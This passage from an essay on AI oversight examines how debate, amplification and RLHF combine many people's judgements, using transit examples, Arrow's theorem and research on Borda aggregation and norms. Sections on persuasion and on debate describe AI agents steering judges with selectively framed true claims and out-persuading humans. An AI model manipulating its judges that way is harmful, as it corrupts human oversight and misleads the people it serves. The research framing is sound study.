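Some people are much more optimistic. Forethought's essay reports that a surprising number of readers of earlier drafts thought a world ruled by one dictator might well turn out close to ideal. They expected such a ruler, in favourable circumstances, to discover what is truly valuable, come to want it and largely achieve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree, and they draw a distinction that shows how much the kind of benevolence matters. One ruler may want to help the poor whatever she learns about ethics, while another may want to do whatever is best and change course on learning that she was wrong. An argument about wheelchair users would move the second ruler, but it might not move the first if her only concern is poverty. People may also have no interest in acting on the results of open-ended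 reflection, however good their advisers are.

Residents might want to check that the judge is as benevolent as promised, but openness can conflict with safety. One way imitative amplification could reduce the risk from AI is by giving a small, trusted group enough power to stop others from launching dangerous systems, and opening up the process could undermine this. Publishing debates would also give the AI a chance to manipulate public opinion, which may be easier than manipulating a few carefully chosen judges. If the process stayed closed, residents would have to trust that the judge is benevolent, and a successor who cared less about them could take away whatever respect they had received.

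### Noticing a dispute and waiting

The third argument, from a passage Irving and Askell call "a hopeful note" in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, doesn't depend on people agreeing or being kind. Although they expect some disputes to outlast reflection, they count a system as aligned if it recognises what it doesn't know and chooses actions that work however the uncertainty turns out. They accept that this isn't always possible. A driver whose brakes have failed must swerve left or right at once, even if unsure which is better. But they think that in long-term safety there is usually time to stop. Doing nothing may not be the best choice, but it is hopefully safe, because it leaves people as they would be without a powerful AI system.

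To use this fallback, a system first has to detect that it faces a dispute. Irving and colleagues want debate judges to reward justified ignorance, which might help. In the holiday debate, Alice might claim that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare. Bob then names an advantage of Bali, and Alice must answer with an advantage of Alaska that the judge can't weigh against it. If she can't, Bob wins. The same reward covers questions that would take too long to settle. If a debate about a game allows 100 moves, Alice can claim that the game will last longer than that. She then plays to delay while Bob plays to win quickly, and if he hasn't won after 100 moves, she has proved her claim.

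Alice has to defend her claim because otherwise pleading ignorance would win every debate. Even then, the best strategy might be to argue that nobody can know anything for certain, which would make debate useless. Irving and colleagues say that developers would notice if agents pleaded ignorance all the time, but might not notice if an agent failed to plead ignorance when it should have and its opponent couldn't win by pointing this out.

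The device finds questions that one judge can't settle, but it can miss disputes between people, because each side may find the question easy. A commuter might rank cheaper fares above the night bus without hesitating, and a night worker might just as easily rank them the other way. Neither would reward Alice for saying that the two can't be compared. The judge's instructions would have to change so that Alice could win by showing that residents disagree. That change would be easy to write, except that someone would have to define how much disagreement counts as a dispute.

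Suppose the city asks 1,000 residents about every proposal, and each has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to even an excellent one. If a single objection counts as a dispute, almost nothing goes ahead, because the chance that nobody objects is 0.99^1000, about 1 in 23,000. If half of the residents have to object, all 20 wheelchair users could protest against stations without lifts and the system would record no dispute. A threshold of 2 per cent would let them stop the plan, but only if all 20 objected. It would also let any 20 residents stop the lifts because they dislike the look of the shafts.

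A simple headcount gives these two objections equal weight. The system could give more weight to strong objections, but then someone must decide how to measure strength, and residents will learn to describe every objection as strong. It could ignore objections that rest on mistakes, but then it must decide who is mistaken. Any of these policies may be sensible, but all are rules for combining preferences, so the third argument relies on the kind of rule it was meant to avoid.

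Once the system has found a dispute, it looks for an action that every side can accept, but there may not be one. Suppose the transit budget has £10 million to spare. Night workers say they will accept only a plan that spends at least £6 million on night service, and commuters want at least £5 million for lower fares. These demands total £11 million, so no plan satisfies both. But the workers may have been exaggerating to improve their position, when they would have settled for £4 million. In that case, the exaggeration hid an acceptable plan that would have left £1 million over.

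That leaves waiting, which protects whatever already exists. Waiting helps night workers if the city already has a night bus, but it hurts wheelchair users if the stations have no lifts, because they can't use the trams for as long as the deliberation lasts. Anyone who likes the present arrangement also has a reason to prolong the dispute. Waiting can also amount to a decision, as it would if the bus operator's contract ran out in March and the service stopped because the city had done nothing.

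The fallback makes more sense for a decision that might be catastrophic, since a year's delay does less harm than an irreversible disaster. Transit plans, school budgets and benefit rules rarely carry that risk. If a system waits whenever people disagree about them, it will mostly harm the people whom current arrangements already serve badly.

### Agreement through persuasion

If judges come to agree after long conversations with AI assistants, they may have thought the question through, or the assistants may simply have persuaded them. Recent experiments suggest that AI systems are very good at persuading people.

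In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human who argued for it. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of humans shifted participants' agreement compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems shifted it, both in percentage points.

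| Human persuaders | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The human debaters included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans.

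The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were wrong.

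The participants weren't necessarily fooled. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the humans, and a person who changes her mind after hearing 37 facts may be better informed. But if false claims persuade about as well as true ones, a change of mind is weak evidence that the judge has moved closer to what she would think after careful reflection.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. Views at reflective equilibrium should last longer than that. This matters for distillation because the Answerer trains on the verdict a judge gives at the time. A model trained on ratings taken straight after these conversations would learn the whole 12.9-point shift, including the part that later faded.

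The participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger, and each heard from one persuader with nobody arguing back. In a debate, a second AI would have a reason to expose false claims, so the results apply more to a judge who relies on a single assistant than to one in a debate.

However, an opponent may not solve the problem. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically that a debate can reach the correct verdict and still let the agents influence the judge's other beliefs. Many sets of true claims can support the same conclusion, and an agent can choose which claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In one example, an agent that has to establish that a bridge is unsafe can use evidence that also repeatedly hints that somebody neglected the maintenance, which the judge was not asked to consider. In the debate protocol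 they analyse, each hint can be too slight for the opponent to challenge successfully, but the hints add up over many rounds.

Holland and colleagues also offer a partial remedy, which lets the opponent challenge a persistent lean across many rounds even if no single statement is far enough off to challenge. This catches the strategy they studied but gives the verifier more work. Their result concerns how much information the transcript contains, and they didn't test whether human judges would notice the hints.

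This could easily happen in a debate about transit. Suppose the question is whether the tram can open on time, and the agent arguing that it can draws all of its evidence from the commuter districts. Every statement is true, and the judge reaches the correct verdict. But the judge has also spent an hour thinking about commuters, and may still think of the city mainly in terms of them when the next question is whether to keep the night bus.

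Researchers could try to distinguish reflection from persuasion by giving two similar panels the same question and true facts. The assistants would present the facts in a different order to each panel, or argue one side to the first panel and the opposite side to the second. If both panels reached the same view, reflection would be a plausible explanation. If the members of each panel agreed but the two panels reached different views, the assistants probably produced the agreement within each panel.

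## The view that every oversight procedure already contains an aggregation rule

Some researchers think that every oversight procedure already contains an aggregation rule. Any procedure that turns many people's judgements into one answer has to combine them somehow, and if developers don't choose how, details of the training set-up will determine it. Even to compare two panels, a researcher has to draw their members and decide what counts as a panel's view, such as the answer most members give, and that is already an aggregation rule.

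Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose the aggregation rule, drawing on social choice theory, the field that studies methods of collective decision. They focus on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of a model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer, and the first model then trains to produce answers that score highly. The usual mathematics assumes that all the comparisons reflect one true set of scores, apart from noise. When the people comparing want different things, no such set exists, but training still produces a single score for each answer. Conitzer and colleagues call this "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

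Conitzer and colleagues expect a principled aggregation method to be fairer, because it would take account of more people. They also expect it to be more accurate on questions of fact, since a varied group is less likely to miss something important, and to be more widely accepted. They warn that improvised methods may marginalise whole groups and create grounds for conflict between people, or between the AI systems that represent them. Replacing the raters with a written list of principles doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still decides who writes the list. The paper asks whom developers should consult, in what form people should answer, what the options are and how to combine the answers. It doesn't recommend one best rule, and it says that these questions need much more research.

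### Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

The choice of rule can decide the outcome by itself. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters who rank three options.

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three voting rules produce three different winners from the same votes. The Borda count gives an option two points for every voter who ranks it first and one for every voter who ranks it second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant run-off removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs starts from the majority preference on each pair of options. Here majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Because these preferences form a cycle, the method drops the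 narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins.

None of these methods is simply correct. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of the following conditions.

- It gives a result whatever rankings people hold.
- The result is a complete ranking, with no cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the result places A above B.
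- Whether A comes above B depends only on how people order A and B, and not on where they put C. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always prevail over everyone else's.

The original versions of debate and amplification meet the first four conditions by giving up the last, non-dictatorship. They have one judge, who is a dictator in Arrow's sense even if kind and well informed.

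There are several ways to avoid the proof's conclusion, some better suited to oversight than others. One is to ask only questions on which opinions have a simple structure. Suppose the question is how many night buses to run each hour, and every judge likes a number less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of judges, the median judge's favourite then beats any other number in a majority vote. This works for quantities, but not for a choice between lower fares, a night bus and lifts, which have no obvious order.

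The system could also leave some pairs of options unranked, which is roughly what it does when it reports a dispute. But if it ranks A above B only when everyone agrees, any resident can block any proposal. Conitzer and colleagues draw the general lesson from the work that followed Arrow's that avoiding dictators, small ruling groups and individual vetoes means weakening independence. The Borda count does this, so an option nobody wants can determine which of two others wins.

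Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so it doesn't cover procedures that also measure how strongly people feel. If lower fares are worth 1 unit to each of 55 commuters and a night bus is worth 3 units to each of 45 night-shift workers, the bus wins by 135 to 55. But this calculation needs a unit that means the same for everybody. If the true figure for each worker is 1 instead of 3, their total falls to 45 and lower fares win. Each worker would choose the bus over lower fares in either case, so their choices can't show which figure is right.

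Lastly, the rule could give each option a probability instead of picking one winner. Conitzer and colleagues point out that language models answer with some randomness anyway, and that a model which always gives the same answer to a controversial question will always leave out some of one side's considerations. The simplest such rule draws one judge at random and follows that judge's preference. Each question still has a dictator, but every judge has the same chance of being chosen. If wheelchair users made up two per cent of the judges, they would decide about 20 of 1,000 separate judgements. This gives them some protection when decisions are small and frequent, but much less in a single decision about whether to build stations with lifts, where they would have only a one in fifty chance of deciding.

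### How pooled comparisons become a Borda count

In ordinary RLHF, nobody chooses an aggregation rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under standard assumptions, the training applies the Borda count anyway.

For example, suppose a hundred judges compare three transit plans. Plan A lowers fares, plan B runs a night bus, and plan C runs the same bus on a slightly worse timetable. The 55 commuters rank A over B over C, and the 45 night-shift workers rank B over C over A. A majority vote on each pair picks A, which beats both B and C by 55 to 45. Drawing one judge at random and adopting that judge's first choice picks A 55 per cent of the time and B 45 per cent.

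Suppose every judge compares every pair once, and the developers train a reward model on the combined results without recording who made each comparison. The judge's identity is then what Siththaranjan and colleagues call "hidden context", information that affects the judgements but is missing from the data.

1. It gives each plan a score, written u. It predicts that a judge will prefer A to B with probability σ(u_A − u_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a larger lead gives a probability closer to 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model.
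2. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Setting the derivative to zero shows that, at the best fit, the number of comparisons the model predicts each plan will win equals the number it did win.
3. Plan A won 55 comparisons against B and 55 against C, which makes 110. Plan B won 45 against A and all 100 against C, which makes 145. Plan C won 45 against A and none against B, which makes 45. These totals are the plans' Borda scores.
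4. A plan with a higher score always has more predicted wins, because it does better against the third plan and wins more than half of the direct contest. The scores must therefore put the plans in the same order as their totals, with B first, then A, then C.

Solving the equations gives scores of about 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. From these scores, the model predicts that 37 per cent of judges prefer A to B, but 55 per cent do. One score per plan can't reproduce all three results, so the fit balances the error on one pair against errors on the others. A chatbot trained to maximise the score will recommend the night bus, which a majority of the judges ranked below lower fares.

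The night bus, plan B, wins only because plan C is included. Without C, A wins by 55 to 45. Everyone prefers B to C, so C has no chance of winning, but including it gives B 100 extra victories. Social choice theorists call two options clones when people rank them the same way against everything else, and C is a clone of B. If the third plan had been a slightly smaller cut in fares instead, A would have gained the 100 extra victories and won by 155 to 90. Conitzer and colleagues say that the Borda count "badly violates" independence from clones, and that near-identical responses may be quite common when a chatbot supplies the options. In that case, the judges' preferences and the model's habits of phrasing would both affect which policy scores best.

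The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any option any score, and pairs drawn with equal probability. The last assumption often fails in practice. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, notes that developers may show raters some kinds of response more than others, and that different groups of raters may judge different pairs. Either practice changes the rule. In the transit example, A overtakes B if the judges see A against B more than four and a half times as often as each of the other pairs. The chapter also describes a similar link for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. In that method, an answer's score reflects how often people would prefer it to an answer drawn from the model's starting version, so the answers that version gives most often affect the score most.

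### What the data leaves out

The Borda count doesn't reliably favour minorities either. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains an assistant for American students applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so their feedback teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. For example, if 80 users each lose 1 unit by reading about the grant and 20 each gain 50, mentioning it produces a net benefit of 920 units, but the comparisons still go 80 to 20 against it.

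An option's Borda count depends on its average position in people's rankings. A plan that ruins somebody's life and a plan that mildly annoys them count the same if each comes last in that person's ranking. Pooled comparisons therefore make it hard to pass the second test of respect, that a procedure never ignores a minority's strongest interests. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system that gave full weight to extreme preferences would cater to whoever holds the most extreme ones.

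A better algorithm for interpreting the comparisons cannot fix this in general. Suppose half the residents of a city want a night bus and half don't. In one city, each supporter would gain 3 units from the bus and each opponent would lose 1, so the average resident would gain 1. In another, each supporter would gain 1 and each opponent would lose 3, so the average resident would lose 1. Judges in both cities split evenly, so their comparisons are identical. An algorithm given only these comparisons must return the same answer for both cities, and that answer will be wrong for one of them.

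Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real reward models. Their dataset held conversations with two possible replies each. Half of the labels recorded which reply was more helpful and honest, and the other half recorded which was less harmful, so the two standards stood in for two groups of judges. A reward model trained on all the labels wasn't given the standard behind each one, and GPT-3.5 supplied half of them so that the type of question wouldn't reveal it. The researchers then tested the models on pairs of replies to prompts that people had written to trick chatbots into doing harm. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful reply 3.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.4 per cent for one trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1 per cent for the one trained on both. The 25.1 per cent rate resulted from mixing the labels, without anyone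 having decided that it was acceptable.

### The rules inside debate and amplification

These results concern RLHF. Debate and amplification use judgements in training differently, and the example of the hundred transit judges shows how much the outcome depends on those details. The example assumes that the judges keep their rankings after hearing the arguments.

If a new judge, drawn at random, decides each round of a debate, the trained system behaves as if it had taken a majority vote. The agents train to win as often as they can, and an agent that proposes lower fares beats one that proposes the night bus in 55 per cent of debates. Both agents therefore learn to propose lower fares every time. The lottery exists only during training, so night workers don't get the 45 per cent of decisions that a lottery over the decisions themselves would give them.

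A model trained to predict the judges' verdicts may decide most of the debates instead. If that model takes both answers as input together, it can learn that judges choose fares over the bus 55 per cent of the time, and the agents again settle on fares. If it scores each answer separately, as an RLHF reward model does, it will rank the bus first.

In amplification by imitation, the system learns to copy people's answers. Suppose the people working on the transit question come from the same hundred. A system that samples from what it has learned will then recommend fares 55 per cent of the time and the bus otherwise. If the developers set it to give its most likely answer, it will always recommend fares.

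| Procedure | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Debate before a randomly drawn judge | A |
| Debate before a model that scores each answer separately | B |
| Imitation, sampling an answer | A 55%, B 45% |
| Imitation, giving the likeliest answer | A |

An engineer could switch between these because of cost or speed without knowing that the switch determines whether the city gets a night bus.

When majorities form a cycle, as with the 23 voters, any proposal in a debate before random judges can be beaten by another. If the two agents answer simultaneously, the best each can do is randomize, and in equilibrium each proposes B 64 per cent of the time, A 27 per cent and C 9 per cent. This result differs from the three that the same voters had already produced.

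### Better judges and lost influence

The people who proposed debate also suggested ways to improve the judging, mostly with questions of fact in mind. When the question is about values, the same measures move influence from some people to others.

Irving and colleagues' first suggestion is a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. This reduces error on factual questions, but on the choice between fares and the night bus it lowers the night workers' chance of prevailing from 45 per cent with one judge to about 43 per cent with three and about 16 per cent with 101. Smaller groups lose far more. Wheelchair users, who are two per cent of riders, would be chosen as a single judge once in 50 draws but would form a majority on only about one panel of three in 845. At least one would sit on roughly one panel in 17, where the other two members could outvote them.

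Giving better judges more weight requires a way to identify them. Irving and colleagues suggest comparing individuals with the majority or using independent tests. They cite psychologists who could partly predict belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, from measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Such a test may well favour people who can follow a long argument about ridership, but it will also favour people who slept well. If commuters score slightly lower than night workers, and the average night worker therefore gets more than 1.22 times the weight of the average commuter, the majority for lower fares disappears. If night workers instead take the test at the end of a shift, their judgments will probably get less weight on every question, including the one about their own bus.

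Voting theorists normally insist on anonymity, the condition that swapping two people's ballots leaves the result unchanged, and weighted judging violates it. Conitzer and colleagues don't treat that as decisive, since some raters are more experienced and some merely repeat what others think. They leave open whether democratic norms apply to training an AI system. The answer probably depends on the question being judged. Few people would object to giving an engineer's opinion extra weight on whether a bridge will hold, but many would object if the question were whether the city needs the bridge.

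*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* goes further and suggests that researchers find or train "superjudges", as forecasting tournaments found "superforecasters". For years, some amateurs in those tournaments predicted world events better than many professionals. Forecasts can be checked against what happens. Irving and Askell suggest checking judges in a similar way, starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know, and they acknowledge that this gets harder as the questions come to involve values. No later event will show that lower fares were the correct choice, so the night workers can learn little from a superjudge's record on physics or history about how she will treat them.

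The article also says that researchers can remove people who still give poor data after training, as long as the filter doesn't introduce too much bias. In the transit example, a plausible filter could go badly wrong. Suppose the developers discard anyone who disagrees with the majority on more than half of the comparisons. The majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C. The commuters agree on all three, while the night workers agree only that B beats C, so the filter removes all 45 night workers. The remaining judges agree perfectly, which looks like a great improvement on most measures of data quality, and pooled training now recommends lower fares.

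Another remedy Irving and colleagues mention is to identify the questions people can't judge with confidence. A dispute over values, such as the one about the night bus, can look like one of these questions because judges keep disagreeing however well the agents argue. If developers drop the dispute from training, the system will learn nothing from people's verdicts on it, and its behaviour on that subject will depend on whatever else shaped the system.

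Before any of the rules above can apply, somebody has to recruit the judges. Irving and Askell think that aligning a very capable system might take thousands to tens of thousands of people and up to tens of millions of short interactions. According to Conitzer and colleagues, researchers have so far found raters mainly through online labour markets such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, contractors such as Scale AI, and purpose-built platforms. People who never do this kind of work have no influence under any of these rules. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, which aim for a small group that resembles the whole population, or letting the people affected elect representatives to do the judging.

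### When a hidden rule does no harm

Even if every oversight procedure contains an aggregation rule, that doesn't mean developers should always write the rule down. In one sense the claim is trivial, since it would be true even of a procedure that ignored the judges and always recommended the same option. It is important only when different rules would lead to different results and the difference matters to somebody.

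Different aggregation rules often choose the same option. If all hundred judges prefer the tram plan to an elevated motorway, majority voting, the Borda count and a random judge all place the tram first. The rules can also agree when the judges are divided. In the example with fares and buses, pooled training and majority voting disagree only when support for A is between a half and two-thirds. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that if judges' opinions of each option vary independently around its average value, with the same distribution for every option, pooled comparisons rank the options by average benefit, which is what many people would want. This condition fairly describes tired or careless judges who basically want the same thing. Judgments about much of what oversight has to check, such as whether a program runs or a proof holds, probably come close to meeting it.

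The description fails when opinions about one option vary much more than opinions about another. Nearly everyone feels much the same about repairing signals, while feelings about lifts range from indifference to desperate need. Agreement among the judges can also hide disagreement among the people they judge for. A panel of contractors who all walk without difficulty may agree that lifts can wait, and every rule will then produce that result.

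A hidden rule may also be harmless if people can undo its results. Suppose the city cancels the night bus for a six-month trial, workers complain, and the council restores it. The rule was poor, but the mistake did little harm, and a year of argument over voting methods might have done more. Judges who know the rule can also tailor their answers to it, though Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters already have an incentive to misreport their preferences under the hidden Borda count.

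But somebody has to notice a mistake before anyone can reverse it. A cancelled bus is easy to notice, but a student whose assistant never mentioned the Pell Grant doesn't know that anything is missing, and she may decide not to apply before she finds out. The company could correct the assistant in an afternoon, but that wouldn't help her. Small omissions spread over millions of conversations are similarly hard to notice, which weakens the case for leaving the rule alone in the systems that give the most advice.

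A sensible middle course is to check whether the choice of rule changes the result before debating which rule is best. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the share of judges who prefer each option in each pair is enough to compute the Borda count, the majority on every pair and the results of some other standard rules. Developers who estimate these shares can therefore compare the winners without collecting new answers. If every rule picks the same option, they can postpone the debate about rules. If the rules pick different options, as with fares and the night bus, whoever runs the training should recognize that choosing a rule means choosing between groups of people.

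Siththaranjan and colleagues also developed a way to detect disagreement. Their version of the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers; the rest came from hidden context. In one version of the method, the share from differences between answers was 89 per cent for the helpfulness labels alone, 77 per cent for the harmlessness labels alone and 53 per cent for the mixture. The lower share for the mixture indicated that something divided the labels, but not what it was. A wide range of scores could help an overseer find a dispute, but it may also mean that the judges were careless, and it wouldn't show who disagreed with whom.

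Pooled data omits some facts about the judges entirely. Suppose one of two judges ranks the plans B, A, C and the other ranks them C, A, B. Plan A is then nobody's first choice but a possible compromise. If the rankings are instead A, B, C and C, B, A, the possible compromise is B. The pooled comparisons are identical in both cases, because each pair of plans splits one to one. A developer who recorded which judge made each comparison could tell the two cases apart. Keeping that record takes little effort while the judges are at work, but nobody can reconstruct it from the pooled results later.

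## The view that people should agree on norms instead of adding up preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that satisfying preferences is the wrong target. This objection applies even if a developer records every judge's comparisons and picks a sensible voting rule, because the developer is still trying to satisfy preferences. The paper proposes that people agree on norms for what an AI system in a particular role should and shouldn't do, and that developers train the system to follow those norms.

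They call the view they oppose "preferentist" and divide it into four theses:

- People act, with some errors, to satisfy their preferences, and a utility function can represent those preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- A system aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible.
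- A system aligned with many people satisfies their combined preferences as far as possible.

The economist John Harsanyi published a theorem in 1955 that provides a serious argument for the last thesis. It concerns a planner who chooses between gambles on behalf of a group. Suppose that each person's preferences and the planner's can be represented by utility functions, and that the planner prefers one gamble to another whenever everyone in the group does. Then the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ. This unanimity condition is close to the first test of respect, that a procedure never chooses what everyone rejects. Anyone who accepts that test and expected utility theory therefore has to add up individual utilities.

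Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumptions about utility. A resident may be unable to rank a quieter street against a shorter journey, and then no single score represents what she wants. They argue that an agent can be rational without such a score. Comparing one person's benefit with another's also requires a moral argument, which utility theory doesn't supply.

They add that when people compare replies in training, they are often judging them against a standard, such as helpfulness, rather than stating preferences about their own lives. In one of their examples, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers may show how much immediate enjoyment the feature would bring, but not whether the chatbot should have it.

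### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would start the norms for a general-purpose assistant from the ideal of a good human assistant, who admits uncertainty about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person and refuses to harm others on request. On the transit question, the AI assistant would explain what the night bus costs and who depends on it, without pretending that one plan is best. That would pass the third test of respect. AI systems in other roles need different norms, which the people affected should negotiate.

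This scheme can still use voting rules to gather information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might get a veto over the story-writing feature, or that developers might give extra weight to the people whom harmful outputs would hurt most. They would judge each rule by whether it serves the agreed standard, so they disagree less than it first seems with researchers who want an explicit aggregation rule.

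Gillian Hadfield, who gave the ICML talk *Alignment is social*, reaches a similar position by looking at how human societies work. Societies classify behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable through formal and informal institutions, and people adjust. This doesn't require giving people identical preferences or averaging the ones they have. For example, a driver who would love to use the bus lane stays out of it. Hadfield thinks a fixed document such as a constitution isn't enough, because these classifications change. She proposes building AI agents that can pick up a community's norms, training models to justify their behaviour in a debate, and using real juries to oversee what models do.

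An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute calls the ability to pick up norms "normative competence", which means detecting social sanctions, working out which behaviour caused them and acting differently afterwards. Current models aren't very good at this. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer into simulated places such as a café, where the other agents followed a hidden, arbitrary norm and a red cross marked anyone who broke it. After 200 steps of learning, Claude Opus 5 finished its task without a violation in 55.3 per cent of test episodes, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44 per cent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its rate rose to 90.7 per cent.

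The models learned mostly from their own violations and little from what happened to others. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as a rule that agents had to keep their distance from members of another group. It observed other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but stopped treating it as a rule only after it was penalized itself.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found a different weakness. A new agent had to learn a norm, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word, before the other agents would share their reasoning with it. When those agents also had habits that nobody enforced, the new agent copied those too, even when it was penalized for doing so.

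Both teams chose arbitrary norms so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew, and familiar norms are probably easier. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol did better when it was given the norm, which is a good reason to write norms down. Copying habits could also do harm. If a city's planning reports have always left out lifts, although nobody decided that they should, a system that can't tell a habit from a norm may leave them out too.

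### What an amplified judge would be asked

Under this approach, the judge in an amplification tree no longer asks "Which outcome is best?" The question becomes "Could each affected person accept this norm?" Suppose the proposed norm is that the system never recommends cancelling a service for people who have no other way to travel, unless it also recommends a replacement. The judge might split the question like this:

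1. Whom would the norm affect, including the people who would pay for the replacement?
2. What would each kind of person lose if the system followed it?
3. What would each lose under the most plausible alternative norm?
4. Does anyone have a reasonable objection to the norm, given what others would lose without it?

Assistants can help a great deal with the first three subquestions. The last one comes from contractualism, a family of theories that base moral or political rules on agreement. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, a principle must be one that nobody could reasonably reject, and individuals' objections are compared one at a time, not added up. A night-shift worker who would lose her job has a stronger objection than a commuter who would pay slightly more, and her objection doesn't get weaker as the number of commuters grows. This approach seems to protect a minority's strongest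 interests much better than counting preference comparisons does.

A norm can also guide small judgements that an organisation's charter doesn't cover. For example, a contractor rating summaries of ridership data could check whether each summary mentions the people who have no other way to travel. Residents could read the norm and see whether the system follows it, which would partly provide the visible fairness that Critch wanted.

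But somebody has to decide which objections are reasonable. In a tree built from one person, such as Hugh, that person decides, and he may dismiss as unreasonable an objection that a wheelchair user considers decisive. If several judges disagree about what is reasonable, the procedure needs a rule for combining their verdicts.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that people with harmful values may negotiate norms that endorse those values. They want AI systems to meet minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no negotiation can lower. A contractualist can answer that the victims of a harmful norm could reasonably reject it, though this works only if the victims are among the people whose objections count. These standards don't settle the dispute over the night bus either, since an honest and lawful system could recommend keeping it or cutting it. Kazeev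 and Phan leave such trade-offs to pluralism.

People may also fail to agree on any norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms that people would agree to in a hypothetical negotiation. They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. Groups could each have their own system if it barely affects anyone else, as with writing assistants, but this wouldn't work for people who share a tram.

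Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) center *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* on hypothetical negotiation. Since real negotiations are slow, they want AI systems to approximate them, using simple rules for routine cases and simulated bargaining for unusual or important ones. They also suggest a form of debate in which each AI debater represents a different stakeholder and a human committee accepts or rejects the resulting deal. The committee would still need a voting rule to make that decision.

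Levine and colleagues tested language models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open an absent colleague's protected file. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to simulate a bargain were almost always right, while models that followed rules did much worse on the cases where the rule fitted badly. However, the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist ideal as their standard. The experiment therefore shows that models can reason this way when asked, but not that the people in the cases would have accepted the deals.

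### Adding gains or multiplying them

To simulate a bargain, a system needs a definition of a good bargain. Levine and colleagues use Nash's bargaining model, which scores a deal by multiplying everyone's gains over having no deal, though they acknowledge other possible definitions, including Scanlon's. Multiplying gains is still a way of aggregating preferences, and it can rank options differently from adding them. Suppose option X gives two people gains of 9 and 1, and option Y gives them 4 and 4. X has the higher sum (10 to 8), but Y has the higher product (16 to 9).

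| Option | Gains | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 and 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Y | 4 and 4 | 8 | 16 |

X has the higher sum, but Y has the higher product. Multiplying favours equality because an extra unit raises the product by a larger proportion when it goes to someone who has little.

The product also doesn't need a unit of benefit that means the same for everyone. Suppose the second person's gains should be three times as large, so that X gives 9 and 3 while Y gives 4 and 12. Y now has the higher sum, 16 to 12, where X had the higher sum before. Y had the higher product before and still does, 48 to 27, because rescaling one person's gains multiplies both products by the same number.

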